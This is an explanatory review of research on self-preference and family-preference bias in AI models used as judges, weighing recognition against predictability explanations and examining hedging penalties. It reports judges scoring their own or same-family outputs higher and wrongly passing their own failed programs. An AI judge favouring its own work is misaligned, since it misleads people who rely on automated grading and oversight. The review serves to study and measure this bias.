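In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images and then scored all 54,000 captions. The researchers rescaled the scores to remove differences between judges and then between caption writers. The final figure is the number of standard deviations by which a judge's rating of its own captions exceeds the average rating from all 12 judges.

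All 12 models favoured their own captions. When the judges could also see captions written by people, the figures ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o at 0.55. The highest possible figure with 12 judges is about 3.3, so InternVL2.5 rated its own captions very differently from how the other judges rated them. This measure doesn't show how many points a judge adds to its own score, because even a small increase would produce a large figure when the other judges agreed closely.

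Removing the human captions raised GPT-4o's figure from 0.55 to 1.08 and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 2.64 to 1.84. A small change to the grading task can therefore change which judge looks fairer.

Koyama and colleagues also looked at four models built on Qwen language models, including Molmo, which comes from a different developer. When these models judged one another, they gave higher-than-average scores in nine of the 12 pairings. This supports the suspicion that a model's family can include models from other companies.

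### Weak, absent and reversed effects

Three other papers checked their judges for family preference and found little or none. Each check was a by-product of research on something else and used only two or three judges, so one unusual judge could determine the result.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to explain the inner workings of 84 small neural networks. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Claude model or a Qwen model. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the explanations against reference descriptions.

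The GPT judge gave the GPT agent 0.48 out of 1 for the quality of its descriptions of individual components, while the Gemini judge gave it 0.58. The Gemini judge also scored the Claude agent 0.09 higher than the GPT judge did, and its own agent 0.07 higher. It was more lenient than the GPT judge, but slightly less so towards its own agent than towards the other two.

The second measure was whether an agent had worked out what the whole network did. The GPT judge passed the GPT agent on 73 percent of tasks, and the Gemini judge passed it on 67 percent. The GPT judge passed the Gemini agent on 85 percent, and the Gemini judge passed it on 90 percent. Khan and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent family advantage, and both judges ranked the four agents in the same order. But each judge passed its own family's agent more often than the other judge did, and the gaps of 6 and 5 points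 are about twice the average effect that Teja and colleagues measured. With 84 tasks, these gaps amount to only four or five verdicts each, so this check is too small to confirm the effect or rule it out.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) found that one judge was stricter with a model from its own family. The study tested whether AI assistants leave out important facts after storing a note that the user prefers short answers. One question was where to put a generator during a storm, and a critical fact was that running it in a garage can cause carbon monoxide poisoning. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 Flash checked whether answers from five models, including GPT-6 Luna, contained such facts.

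The GPT judge found 62 percent of the critical facts in GPT-6 Luna's answers, and the Qwen judge found 82 percent, a gap of 20 points. The GPT judge was also stricter on the other four models, but by only 12 to 18 points. This is evidence against favouritism by the GPT judge, but with only two judges, we can't tell which one was unusual. The Qwen judge may have been especially generous to GPT-6 Luna, or the wording of that model's warnings may have left more room for disagreement.

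Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) report the clearest reversal in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*. Large Gemma, Llama and Qwen models judged which of two pieces of feedback on a short story was more constructive. Smaller models from the same three families had written much of the feedback, so no judge graded its own text. Like Awuni and colleagues, they compared each family's win rate from its own judge with its average win rate from the other judges.

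The result was +3.80 percentage points for Gemma, +2.63 for Llama and −2.78 for Qwen. The Qwen judge rated Qwen feedback less favourably than the other judges did. The average across the three families was only about 1.2 points.

These family effects are no larger than ordinary disagreements between judges. On the same measure, the Gemma judge rated Llama's feedback 5.07 points lower than the other judges did, and the Llama judge rated Gemma's 4.15 points lower. The negative result for Qwen suggests that judges do not always favour their own family, but Stahl and colleagues give no margin of error for any of these figures, so it might not appear in another sample.

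### The judge matters more than the medical specialty

The size of the effect depends most on the judge. In the medical study, the judges' biases ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places, although all eight read the same answers and followed the same instructions. Answer quality didn't explain which judges were more biased. The two GPT judges had the largest biases, but the panel ranked their answers second and fourth.

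A judge's developer isn't enough to predict its bias. The GPT-5.6 models were the most biased judges of medical answers, while the older GPT-4o was among the least biased judges of captions. In the panel of Awuni and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 gave its own family 7.6 points more support than other judges did, but in the story-feedback study a large Qwen 2.5 model gave its family 2.8 points less. A bias measured on one task may not predict the bias of the same family's judges on another.

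The bias varied little by medical specialty. Ansari and colleagues found a positive average bias in every specialty, from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine. That range of about 0.6 places is less than a quarter of the range between judges. Specialty accounted for 5.7 percent of the variation between questions, and when the researchers shuffled the specialty labels at random, they got a figure at least that high about 19 percent of the time (p = 0.19).

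This stability suggests that a judge that favours its own answers in cardiology will probably do so in neurology too. But the specialties differ mainly in their medical facts, and the judges applied the same five criteria to all of them. Daniel's question differs more fundamentally from a clinical one, because people disagree about which values should determine the answer.

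## Do judges recognise their own text, or favour whatever is predictable to them?

When Ansari and colleagues hid the names of the models, all eight judges still ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. The judges must have been responding to something in the answers. A judge may recognise its own writing and score it higher for that reason. It may instead favour text it finds predictable, whoever wrote it, and its own text is usually the most predictable.

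### What each explanation predicts

Suppose GPT-5 wrote answer C, the gentle, hedged reply to Daniel, and a person happened to write a reply in very similar words. If GPT-5 as a judge favours text that is predictable to it, it should score the two replies about equally. If it favours text it recognises as its own, it should score C higher, provided it can tell the two apart. In that case, telling GPT-5 that it wrote the person's reply should also raise that reply's score, whereas a preference for predictable text gives no reason to expect the label to change the score.

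Family preference is easier to explain by predictability than by self-recognition. GPT-5 Mini didn't write C, so it could only recognise C as its own by mistake. But models with shared training tend to predict similar words, so C should be fairly predictable to GPT-5 Mini.

Both explanations could be partly right, and a judge might even recognise its own text by its predictability. To separate them, researchers need to vary either what the judge is told about authorship while keeping the text fixed, which is easy, or how predictable the text is while keeping its quality fixed, which has proved very hard.

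### Training models to recognise their own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues ran the first major test of the recognition explanation in 2024. They had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. The models wrote one sentence per XSUM article and three or four short highlights per CNN/DailyMail article. Both collections also include human-written summaries.

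The researchers then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one from another source. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which one the model had written. They presented every pair in both orders and averaged the probability that the model gave to its own summary.

All three models identified their own summaries more than half the time, and GPT-4 was right 73.5 percent of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the two GPT models. The task was harder when the models saw only one summary. Llama 2's average confidence that it had written a summary stayed between 0.71 and 0.73, whoever the author was.

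In their main experiment, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on summaries of 500 articles to pick their own summary out of a pair. Both models became more than 90 percent accurate on new articles. As they got better at recognising their own summaries, they favoured them more, and the relationship was roughly linear. Training on one news collection had the same effect when the models were tested on the other.

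The researchers checked whether fine-tuning had taught the models to write better summaries, which would have justified the preference, and found that it hadn't. Excluding the runs that ruined a model's writing, the judges' average preference for the new summaries over the old ones was 0.46, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, picking the more readable one or always answering "1". These models fell on the same line, which they took as evidence that fine-tuning hadn't created the link. At least one of these controls is weak evidence, because a model that always answers "1" must land at the midpoint. It picks its own summary exactly half the time on both questions once the two orders are averaged.

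A bigger problem is that the two questions look almost the same, since both give the model two summaries and ask it to choose one. Training a model to choose its own summary for one question could make it more likely to do so for the other, even if it doesn't normally use authorship to judge quality.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully establish that self-recognition causes self-preference. They had no human ratings of the summaries' quality. They also showed that models with better recognition had stronger self-preference, but not that a model preferred a particular summary because it recognised the summary as its own.

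### Can models recognise their own text without training?

If ordinary judges can't recognise their own text, recognition can't explain their favouritism. The results so far conflict.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that ten models performed poorly when asked whether they had written a given text. Only about one text in ten was the model's own, so always answering "no" would score about 90 percent. Most models scored lower than that, and their accuracy fell further on longer texts. When they had to pick the author from the ten models, they did little better than chance.

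Ackerman and colleagues had more success with a small chat model, Llama 3 8B (*From Implicit to Explicit*, 2025). It recognised its own writing across several kinds of text, while the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, did poorly. By adjusting a pattern in the chat model's internal activity, they could also make the model claim or deny having written a text. This suggests that at least one model has an internal signal connected to authorship, but it doesn't show that the signal affects scores when nobody asks the model about authorship.

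Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition. According to the summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), their models picked whichever answer seemed best, regardless of who had written it.

That finding suggests another explanation for the correlation in the news-summary study. If a model answers "Which did you write?" by picking the summary it prefers, its recognition and self-preference scores will rise and fall together, even though recognition isn't causing the preference. Llama 2's results fit this explanation well. Before any fine-tuning, its confidence that it had written an XSUM summary correlated at 0.73 with its confidence that the summary was better (1 would be perfect agreement), yet it couldn't tell its summaries from those of the GPT models. The fine-tuned models are different because they could recognise their own work, but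 ordinary judges aren't trained to do that.

### How to measure predictability

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The same process can measure how surprising an existing text is, by checking what probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

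Perplexity = exp(−[ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N] / N)

This is the same as multiplying the probabilities, taking the Nth root and dividing 1 by the result. Suppose a judge reads the three words "Tell her gently" and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the judge's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. If another judge gave each word a probability of 0.5, its perplexity would be 2, so the same text would be more predictable to it.

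A model tends to generate tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for that model. If judges favour text with low perplexity, they will tend to favour their own even if they don't recognise it.

### Comparing judges with human voters

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea on answers and human votes from Chatbot Arena. They first measured how biased eight judges were, using a standard from research on fairness. The standard requires a judge to agree with people equally often whether people preferred the judge's own answer or the other one:

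Bias = share of agreement when people preferred the judge's own answer − share of agreement when people preferred the other answer

Of the eight judges, GPT-4 had the largest bias towards its own answers. People preferred its answer in 1,960 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852, or 94 percent. They preferred the other answer in 278, and GPT-4 agreed in 118, or 42 percent. The bias score is the difference between these two rates, 0.52. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two early open models, also showed clear bias, but three judges had slightly negative scores.

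This measure can make an impartial judge look biased if its own answers are usually better. Suppose a judge's answer is better in 900 of 1,000 comparisons, and that people and the judge each pick the better answer 90 percent of the time, making their mistakes independently. People will then prefer the judge's answer 820 times, and the judge will agree with 730 of those votes, or 89 percent. They will prefer the other answer 180 times, but half of those votes will be mistakes, and the judge will agree with only 90, or 50 percent. The difference gives the judge a bias score of 0.39 without any favouritism. People preferred GPT-4's answers in 88 percent of its comparisons, so much of its 0.520 score could have arisen this way.

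The perplexity test doesn't depend on that figure. Wataoka and colleagues calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers in each pair and grouped pairs with similar differences. Within each group, they compared how often a judge chose an answer with how often people chose it. The comparison with people is needed because predictable text might be better, in which case people would prefer it too.

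Four of the six judges in this test favoured predictable text more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models that the researchers added later. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For four of the six judges, results were similar in both groups when the answers differed in perplexity by a similar amount. Authorship therefore seemed to add little to the effect of predictability. This is the best evidence that judges can favour their own text without recognising it.

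The perplexity test leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain the probabilities they needed. A preference for predictable text also didn't always produce self-preference. oasst-pythia-12B favoured predictable text more than people did, and its own answers were more predictable to it than other models' answers, yet its self-preference score was slightly negative.

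Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may reward answers that follow its own policies. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 began with the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 chose its own.

### Predictability within a family

Awuni and colleagues extended the idea to family preference. No judge in their panel graded its own writing, so judges correctly recognising their own text couldn't explain the family lift. For each answer, the researchers recorded the average log-probability per token that the judge gave to the first 400 characters. This is another form of perplexity, and values closer to zero mean the text was more predictable to the judge.

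The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, the same as for the two judges in the "Tell her gently" example. A judge therefore typically gave a token about twice the probability when the answer came from its own family.

The researchers then measured how much of the family preference remained after adjusting for this difference. In a statistical model that already controlled for answer quality, length and overall similarity of style, being from the judge's family was associated with about 35 percent higher odds of the judge's support (a coefficient of 0.299). Adding predictability cut the coefficient by 61 percent to 0.116, or about 12 percent higher odds. The remaining effect was still statistically significant.

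Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding that predictability causes 61 percent of family preference, because the same training could make a family's text both more predictable and more appealing to its judges. For example, GPT-5 Mini might have learned both to write gentle replies and to reward gentleness. It would then find answer C predictable and score it highly, but making C more surprising while keeping it just as gentle wouldn't change the score.

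Predictability could also be a sign of quality. Clear, well-organised writing is easier to predict, and a judge may be right to reward it. The 61 percent is not a precise share of the effect, because adding a predictor to this kind of model can change the other coefficients even if the new predictor explains none of the original effect. The measure also covers only the start of each answer, so it may miss some relevant predictability.

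Awuni and colleagues say that a direct test would vary an answer's predictability while holding its quality fixed. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes an attempt to create materials for such a test. The researchers had a small model called Zephyr write very short stories from twelve prompts. They tried three ways of making stories that differed in predictability and paired finished stories of similar length. But judged quality changed along with predictability, so they could not isolate the effect of predictability.

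The same paper gives some reason to doubt the predictability explanation. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, made a model's writing more predictable but barely changed how strongly it favoured predictable writing as a judge. However, every pair in the main experiment compared stories from two different training stages, so a preference for stories from the later stage could have hidden a preference for predictable ones.

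### Testing both explanations on the same judges

Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations in an appendix to their rubric study, using nine open-weight judges. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own output by the rate at which it wrongly passes output from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and 1.5 means the judge is 50 percent more likely to wrongly pass its own output than an unrelated model's.

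The researchers used three benchmarks. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and IFEval tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, so a program can check the answers to both. HealthBench contains medical conversations and has no answer key, so they treated the majority vote of five judges as correct.

To test predictability, they divided the outputs each judge read into four equal groups by perplexity and calculated the ratio within each group. Outputs in the same group were about equally predictable, so the ratio should have been close to 1 if predictability explained everything. To test recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written each output. Among the outputs the judge had written, they then compared those it claimed with those it didn't.

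| Benchmark | Ratio in the most predictable quarter | Ratio when the judge claimed its own output | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On code, the ratio of 1.48 suggests that predictability isn't the whole explanation. But a quarter of all outputs is a broad group, and a judge's own outputs may still have been the most predictable in it. The estimate is also imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). The other three quarters provide little evidence because judges' own outputs rarely fell into them.

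The HealthBench figure of 1.03 is weaker evidence than it looks. The nine judges' ratios on that benchmark averaged about 1 before any matching, so there was almost no overall self-preference that predictability could explain. On IFEval, the ratio in the most predictable quarter was below 1, but its confidence interval included 1.

Judges were 88 percent more likely to pass their own failed programs than other models' when they claimed to have written them, and 28 percent less likely when they didn't. Pombal and colleagues see this as support for the idea that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. However, a judge that can't find the bug in a program might both pass it and claim it, just as the models in the study by Davidson and colleagues claimed whatever looked best. The judge would then be claiming the program because it thought the program was good.

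On HealthBench, judges were about as lenient with outputs they claimed as their own as with unrelated models' outputs, but they were stricter with their own outputs that they didn't claim. On IFEval, the difference was small enough to be chance.

The ratio also rose with the length of the judges' own outputs. Between the shortest quarter and the longest, it rose from 0.90 to 5.32 on code and from 0.96 to 1.10 on HealthBench. Pombal and colleagues think longer outputs may be harder to evaluate, which would allow more mistakes in the judge's favour.

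### Showing the judge who wrote each answer

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether stated authorship affects judges' preferences by labelling news summaries with their source and sometimes swapping the labels, without changing the text. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label, even when another source had written it. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2 didn't respond clearly to the labels on either dataset.

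Ansari and colleagues used only true labels. They had the same eight judges rank the answers to 200 of their clinical questions again, with each model's name shown beside its answer. If recognition drove the bias and judges often failed to recognise their own answers, showing the names should have made the bias stronger.

When the names were shown, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The change was −0.094 places (95 percent confidence interval −0.148 to −0.040), or about 8 percent of the bias. GPT-5.6 Sol still ranked its own answers 2.90 places higher than the other judges did, compared with 2.98 when the names were hidden. Only Claude Opus 5 showed a statistically significant drop after correction for testing eight judges.

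Ansari and colleagues conclude that style, formatting or ways of reasoning probably matter more than explicit knowledge of who wrote the answer. That seems likely, but the test has a weakness. Names help a judge find its own answer only if it knows its own name. The instructions described the judge as an expert US physician, and GPT-5.6 Sol may not know that it is GPT-5.6 Sol. The names could also have changed the rankings because of the other models' reputations.

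Chae and colleagues avoided both problems by leaving out the names. They reused the sets of story ingredients from their blind experiment, which had found no overall self-preference after controls. For each of ten judges, they found 40 pairs of selections that the judge had scored almost equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. They then showed the judge each selection separately, labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model", with half of the labels false.

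| Who made the selection | Average score when labelled as the judge's own | Average score when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The selection's true source made almost no difference, partly because the researchers chose pairs that the judge had already scored almost equally. That choice of pairs doesn't explain the label's effect, since each selection appeared with both labels.

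All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's. Compared with the earlier blind scores, six judges raised their scores under the first label and lowered them under the second. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the first label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the second. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but by less when the selection was labelled as its own.

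The researchers repeated the test on 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a standard style. Telling a judge that it had written a proposal raised overall scores by about 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10 and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Predictability can't explain these results, because the text stayed the same. Chae and colleagues argue that their blind experiment is also evidence against the predictability explanation. Each model's selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made them in 50.7 percent of cases. A judge's own selections should therefore have been familiar to it, yet it didn't favour them overall. This argument is less convincing, because the researchers didn't measure how predictable the selections were to each judge, and the design excluded familiar phrasing.

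The experiment shows that judges can change a score when told they wrote the text, but not that they recognise their own text when grading blind. The distinction matters in practice because some systems tell the model it wrote the text by asking it to review and improve "your previous answer".

### What each explanation accounts for

Predictability is the better explanation for favouritism in blind grading. It can explain why judges favour answers from other models in their family, and in the Chatbot Arena test, authorship made almost no difference for most judges once predictability was accounted for. But the evidence is mostly correlational, and predictability may be a proxy for something else, such as a shared style or a shared idea of a good answer. Recognition has weaker support, since many models struggle to identify their own text. Telling judges who wrote an answer clearly can change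 scores, although showing the models' names had little effect on the medical rankings.

Neither explanation has been properly tested on the most biased judges. The likelihood analyses cover open-weight models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly. The perplexity test did not include GPT-4. Nobody has published a comparable test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the largest bias in the medical study, so it is unclear how much of Sol's bias predictability explains.

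None of these experiments focused on value-laden text. The judges graded news summaries, general chat, code, medical answers, story ingredients and research proposals. Some Chatbot Arena conversations probably involved moral questions, but Wataoka and colleagues didn't report them separately. HealthBench comes closest in some respects, because its criteria include how sensitively a model communicates, but its conversations are mainly about health.

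Predictability would also be harder to interpret on a moral dilemma. If GPT-5 usually advises people to tell the truth, "Tell her" will be more predictable to it than "Don't tell her", so the advice would make answer A more predictable than answer B, even though both are equally blunt. A likelihood analysis like the one by Awuni and colleagues wouldn't show whether GPT-5 preferred A for its familiar wording or because it gives the advice GPT-5 would give. Comparing A with C, which gives the same verdict, would avoid most of this problem.

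## Do shared habits of writing, such as hedging and caveats, raise the score?

Judges usually find their own family's text predictable, but that doesn't tell us which features raise its score. Register may be one of them. Models in a family may share a register because their developer trained them in similar ways, and a judge may give higher scores to the register its own training taught it to produce. Answer C offers sympathy, caveats and a soft recommendation. If both parts of this hypothesis are true and GPT models usually answer dilemmas this way, a GPT judge should score C higher than outside judges do, even when the competing answer is A, which gives Daniel the same advice.

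Hedging is easy to test because researchers can add or remove phrases such as "perhaps" or "I'm not sure" without changing the rest of an answer.

### General and family-specific taste

A judge might give lower scores to hedging in any family's answers, or it might give higher scores to answers that hedge about as much as its own family normally does. These are easy to confuse, but a penalty that all judges apply equally can't cause family preference. If every judge took a point off hedged answers, the families that hedge most would get lower scores from every judge, including their own. In the formula used by Awuni and colleagues, the lost point would lower b(c), the family's average strength, and leave the interaction g(j, c) unchanged.

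Differences in how judges score hedging can cause family preference, even if none of them rewards it. Suppose a GPT answer contains four hedges and a Claude answer contains two, and that a GPT judge takes off 0.1 points per hedge while a Claude judge takes off 0.3. Hedging then puts the GPT answer 0.2 points behind the Claude answer with the GPT judge, but 0.6 points behind with the Claude judge.

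| Judge | Points off the GPT answer | Points off the Claude answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Claude | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both judges penalise the GPT answer more, but the GPT judge does so by less. The part of the interaction that comes from hedging is:

Interaction = −(judge's penalty − average penalty) × (family's hedging − average hedging)

For the GPT judge and the GPT answer, the interaction is −(0.1 − 0.2) × (4 − 3) = 0.1 points. It is also 0.1 points for the Claude judge and the Claude answer. A judge that penalises hedging can therefore still favour a family that hedges, if it penalises hedging less than other judges do.

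### Do families have their own register?

*FAID* (2025), a study of detecting machine-written text, found that three Gemini models used common words and phrases at nearly identical rates in scientific abstracts. This is only weak evidence that the Gemini family has its own style, because abstracts on the same subjects would share much of their vocabulary whoever wrote them.

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) describes traits closer to what most readers would call style. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Argon could tell texts from the three biggest labs apart almost perfectly, and they explained each decision. They described GPT texts as hedged and open about missing information, with frequent aphorisms. They described Claude texts as charitable to opposing views and drily witty, with quiet endings. A model's stated reason may not be what decided its answer, but the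 three models gave largely the same descriptions. The traits were not unique to one company's models, since Kimi K3 shared Claude's and Grok 4.7 shared GPT's.

*Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) analysed texts about health misinformation and found that a model's generation, 2024 or 2026, predicted its writing style better than its family did. A judge could therefore write more like a model of the same generation from another family than like a later model from its own.

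### How judges treat expressions of uncertainty

In an early test, reported in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to insert expressions of certainty or doubt into answers without changing whether the answers were correct. In one experiment, Llama 3 70B compared answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. The stronger model won 58.6 percent of the comparisons at first, but only 22.8 percent after the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to its answers. Llama belongs to neither model's family, so family preference can't explain the drop, which shows a general bias against hedging.

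The size of the penalty depended on the judge. In another experiment, five judges marked answers to factual questions against a reference answer, so tone should have made no difference. When GPT-4's correct answers expressed doubt, the share that Llama 3 8B marked as correct fell from 95.0 to 47.8 percent. With GPT-4o as judge, it fell from 92.7 to 73.7 percent, but with GPT-4 Turbo it rose slightly, from 86.5 to 88.5 percent. Human judges were almost unaffected, with 87.3 percent accuracy on plain answers and 87.0 percent on hedged ones. Some of the inserted phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", were strong enough that a judge might reasonably have treated them as a partial refusal.

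Newer models still give hedged writing lower scores. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one twice, once in confident language and once in tentative language, with instructions to preserve the scientific content, length and structure. The tentative versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the originals 1.5. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

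| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Tentative version scored higher | Average scores (confident / tentative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 / 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 / 7.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 / 5.3 |

(The remaining papers received the same score for both versions.)

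All six reviewers favoured the confident versions. At the researchers' acceptance threshold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version but rejected the tentative one for 21.0 percent of papers, and did the reverse for 2.8 percent. Adding hedges to the confident versions alone lowered the scores from the GPT, Claude and Gemini reviewers, while removing emphatic words had less effect. The rewriting may have weakened some claims as well as their tone, because the tentative versions scored 0.895 out of 1 on an automatic check of factual consistency, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones.

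Judges may give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty partly because of their training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which developers use to score answers while training other models. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

### Does a judge favour its own family's style?

Hedging lowered papers' peer-review scores by about 0.1 points with the GPT reviewer and 0.4 with the Claude reviewer, which is weak evidence that judges from different families treat hedging differently. If GPT models hedge more than Claude models, as the detectors' descriptions suggest, these penalties would favour each judge's own family, as in the example with four and two hedges. But the detectors described newer models and didn't count hedges. The GPT reviewer also gave both versions the same score 72 percent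 of the time, so its smaller penalty may only mean that it rarely changed its score for any reason.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested style more directly. It measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate a group of other models gave them. In one comparison, the base models Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B each judged their own answers against the other's. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both sets of answers in the same "attractive" style. Self-preference fell from 3.3 to 1.4 percentage points for the 70B model and from 18.7 to 7.2 for the 8B model. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote answers from two Qwen models in a "humorous" style, self-preference fell from 2.0 to 1.2 points for the larger model and from 8.4 to 5.9 for the smaller one.

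These results suggest that style contributes to self-preference, but they don't show that judges prefer their own family's style. The two models in each pair came from the same family, and neither new style was about hedging. Rewriting may also have brought the weaker model's answers closer in quality to the stronger model's. That alone would make an undecided judge look less biased, because the other models' preference for its answers would rise closer to 50 percent.

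The scores also depend heavily on which models the researchers use for comparison. Llama 3.1 70B's self-preference was 0.4 points with DeepSeek-V3 included, but 3.3 points when they left it out for the style test. That difference is larger than the drop they measured after changing the style.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same collection of conversations. Llama's self-preference fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points, and Qwen's fell from 2.1 to 1.1. The paper labels the starting models "Instruct", but they appear to be the base models. The developers' own chat versions, trained on different data, scored 6.1 and 7.6. The hypothesis predicts these drops, because shared training should give two models a similar writing style. But shared training could also give them similar standards for a good answer, which would reduce self-preference even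 if style had no effect.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found mixed evidence that shared style causes self-preference. Replacing some words with synonyms reduced self-preference. But when the judge paraphrased the competing answer, putting both answers in its own style, it became more likely to wrongly choose its own answer. If style were the main cause, self-preference should have fallen. The paper explains that once the styles match, the judge favours the answer whose content it agrees with.

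*Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that post-training made little difference to judges' preference for predictable writing. If judges favoured the style they were trained to write in, post-training should have changed their preferences more.

Awuni and colleagues looked for a link between style and family preference and didn't find one. They measured similarity using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that similar texts have similar numbers. This similarity did not predict which answers judges supported (p = 0.91). Adjusting for length also didn't reduce the family effect. They caution that embeddings capture broad similarity rather than individual features such as hedging, lists or formatting. A and C would probably have similar embeddings because they give the same advice on the same question, even though one is blunt and the other hedged. The null result therefore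 provides very little evidence about whether hedging raises the score.

Models' shared taste in writing can be much stronger than their preference for their own style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77 percent of the time, while people chose them 36 percent of the time. After accounting for each writer's general appeal and each judge's general liking for model-written text, models favoured their own descriptions by only 1.9 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The study used older models and had only one pair from the same developer, so it can't rule out family preference in current judges.

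### When a caveat is part of the answer

Five seconds is 5,000 milliseconds whether or not the writer sounds sure, so a hedge adds nothing to the answer. On a moral dilemma, a caveat can be just as empty, or it can state something that matters to the decision. Compare two ways of softening answer A:

- "I may be wrong about this, but tell her."
- "Tell her, unless she has said she doesn't want bad news."

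The first changes only how confident the answer sounds. The second makes the advice depend on Ruth's wishes, and Daniel should act differently if she has said this. A judge that marks both down for hedging would be penalising the second for raising a relevant moral consideration.

Answer C contains both kinds of caveat. The sentence "This is a painful position to be in" gives Daniel no advice, but the one about what Ruth really wants to know gives him something to find out before he speaks to her. The remark that others might reasonably choose differently is itself a moral claim, because it implies that withholding the news could be defensible.

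People can also disagree about how confident an answer should be. If thoughtful people disagree about whether to tell Ruth, A may sound too certain, and a judge could reasonably prefer C for acknowledging the disagreement. But a model that adds the same acknowledgement to every dilemma could be preferred for it without having considered the case. A judge that rewards its family's caveats may therefore be rewarding good moral reasoning, mere habit, or both.

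### Rubrics also take sides

Some judges' instructions cover hedging. The scoring guide for Petrova and Burden's alignment benchmark describes a score of 4 out of 5 as an appropriate answer that may "contain slight hedging, imperfect framing, or miss some nuance". The pass mark is 4, so an answer with slight hedging can still pass, but it may lose a point. The guide also treats missing nuance as a flaw, so removing a caveat could reduce hedging but lose nuance.

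A one-point penalty for hedging can affect a close ranking. Claude 4.5 Opus averaged 4.65 on this benchmark and GPT-5.2 averaged 4.53. Taking one point off 12 percent of GPT-5.2's answers would be enough to produce that gap. Petrova and Burden compared Claude's scores with those of outside judges, but a penalty in the rubric would affect all the judges, so agreement between them couldn't rule out that the penalty produced the gap.

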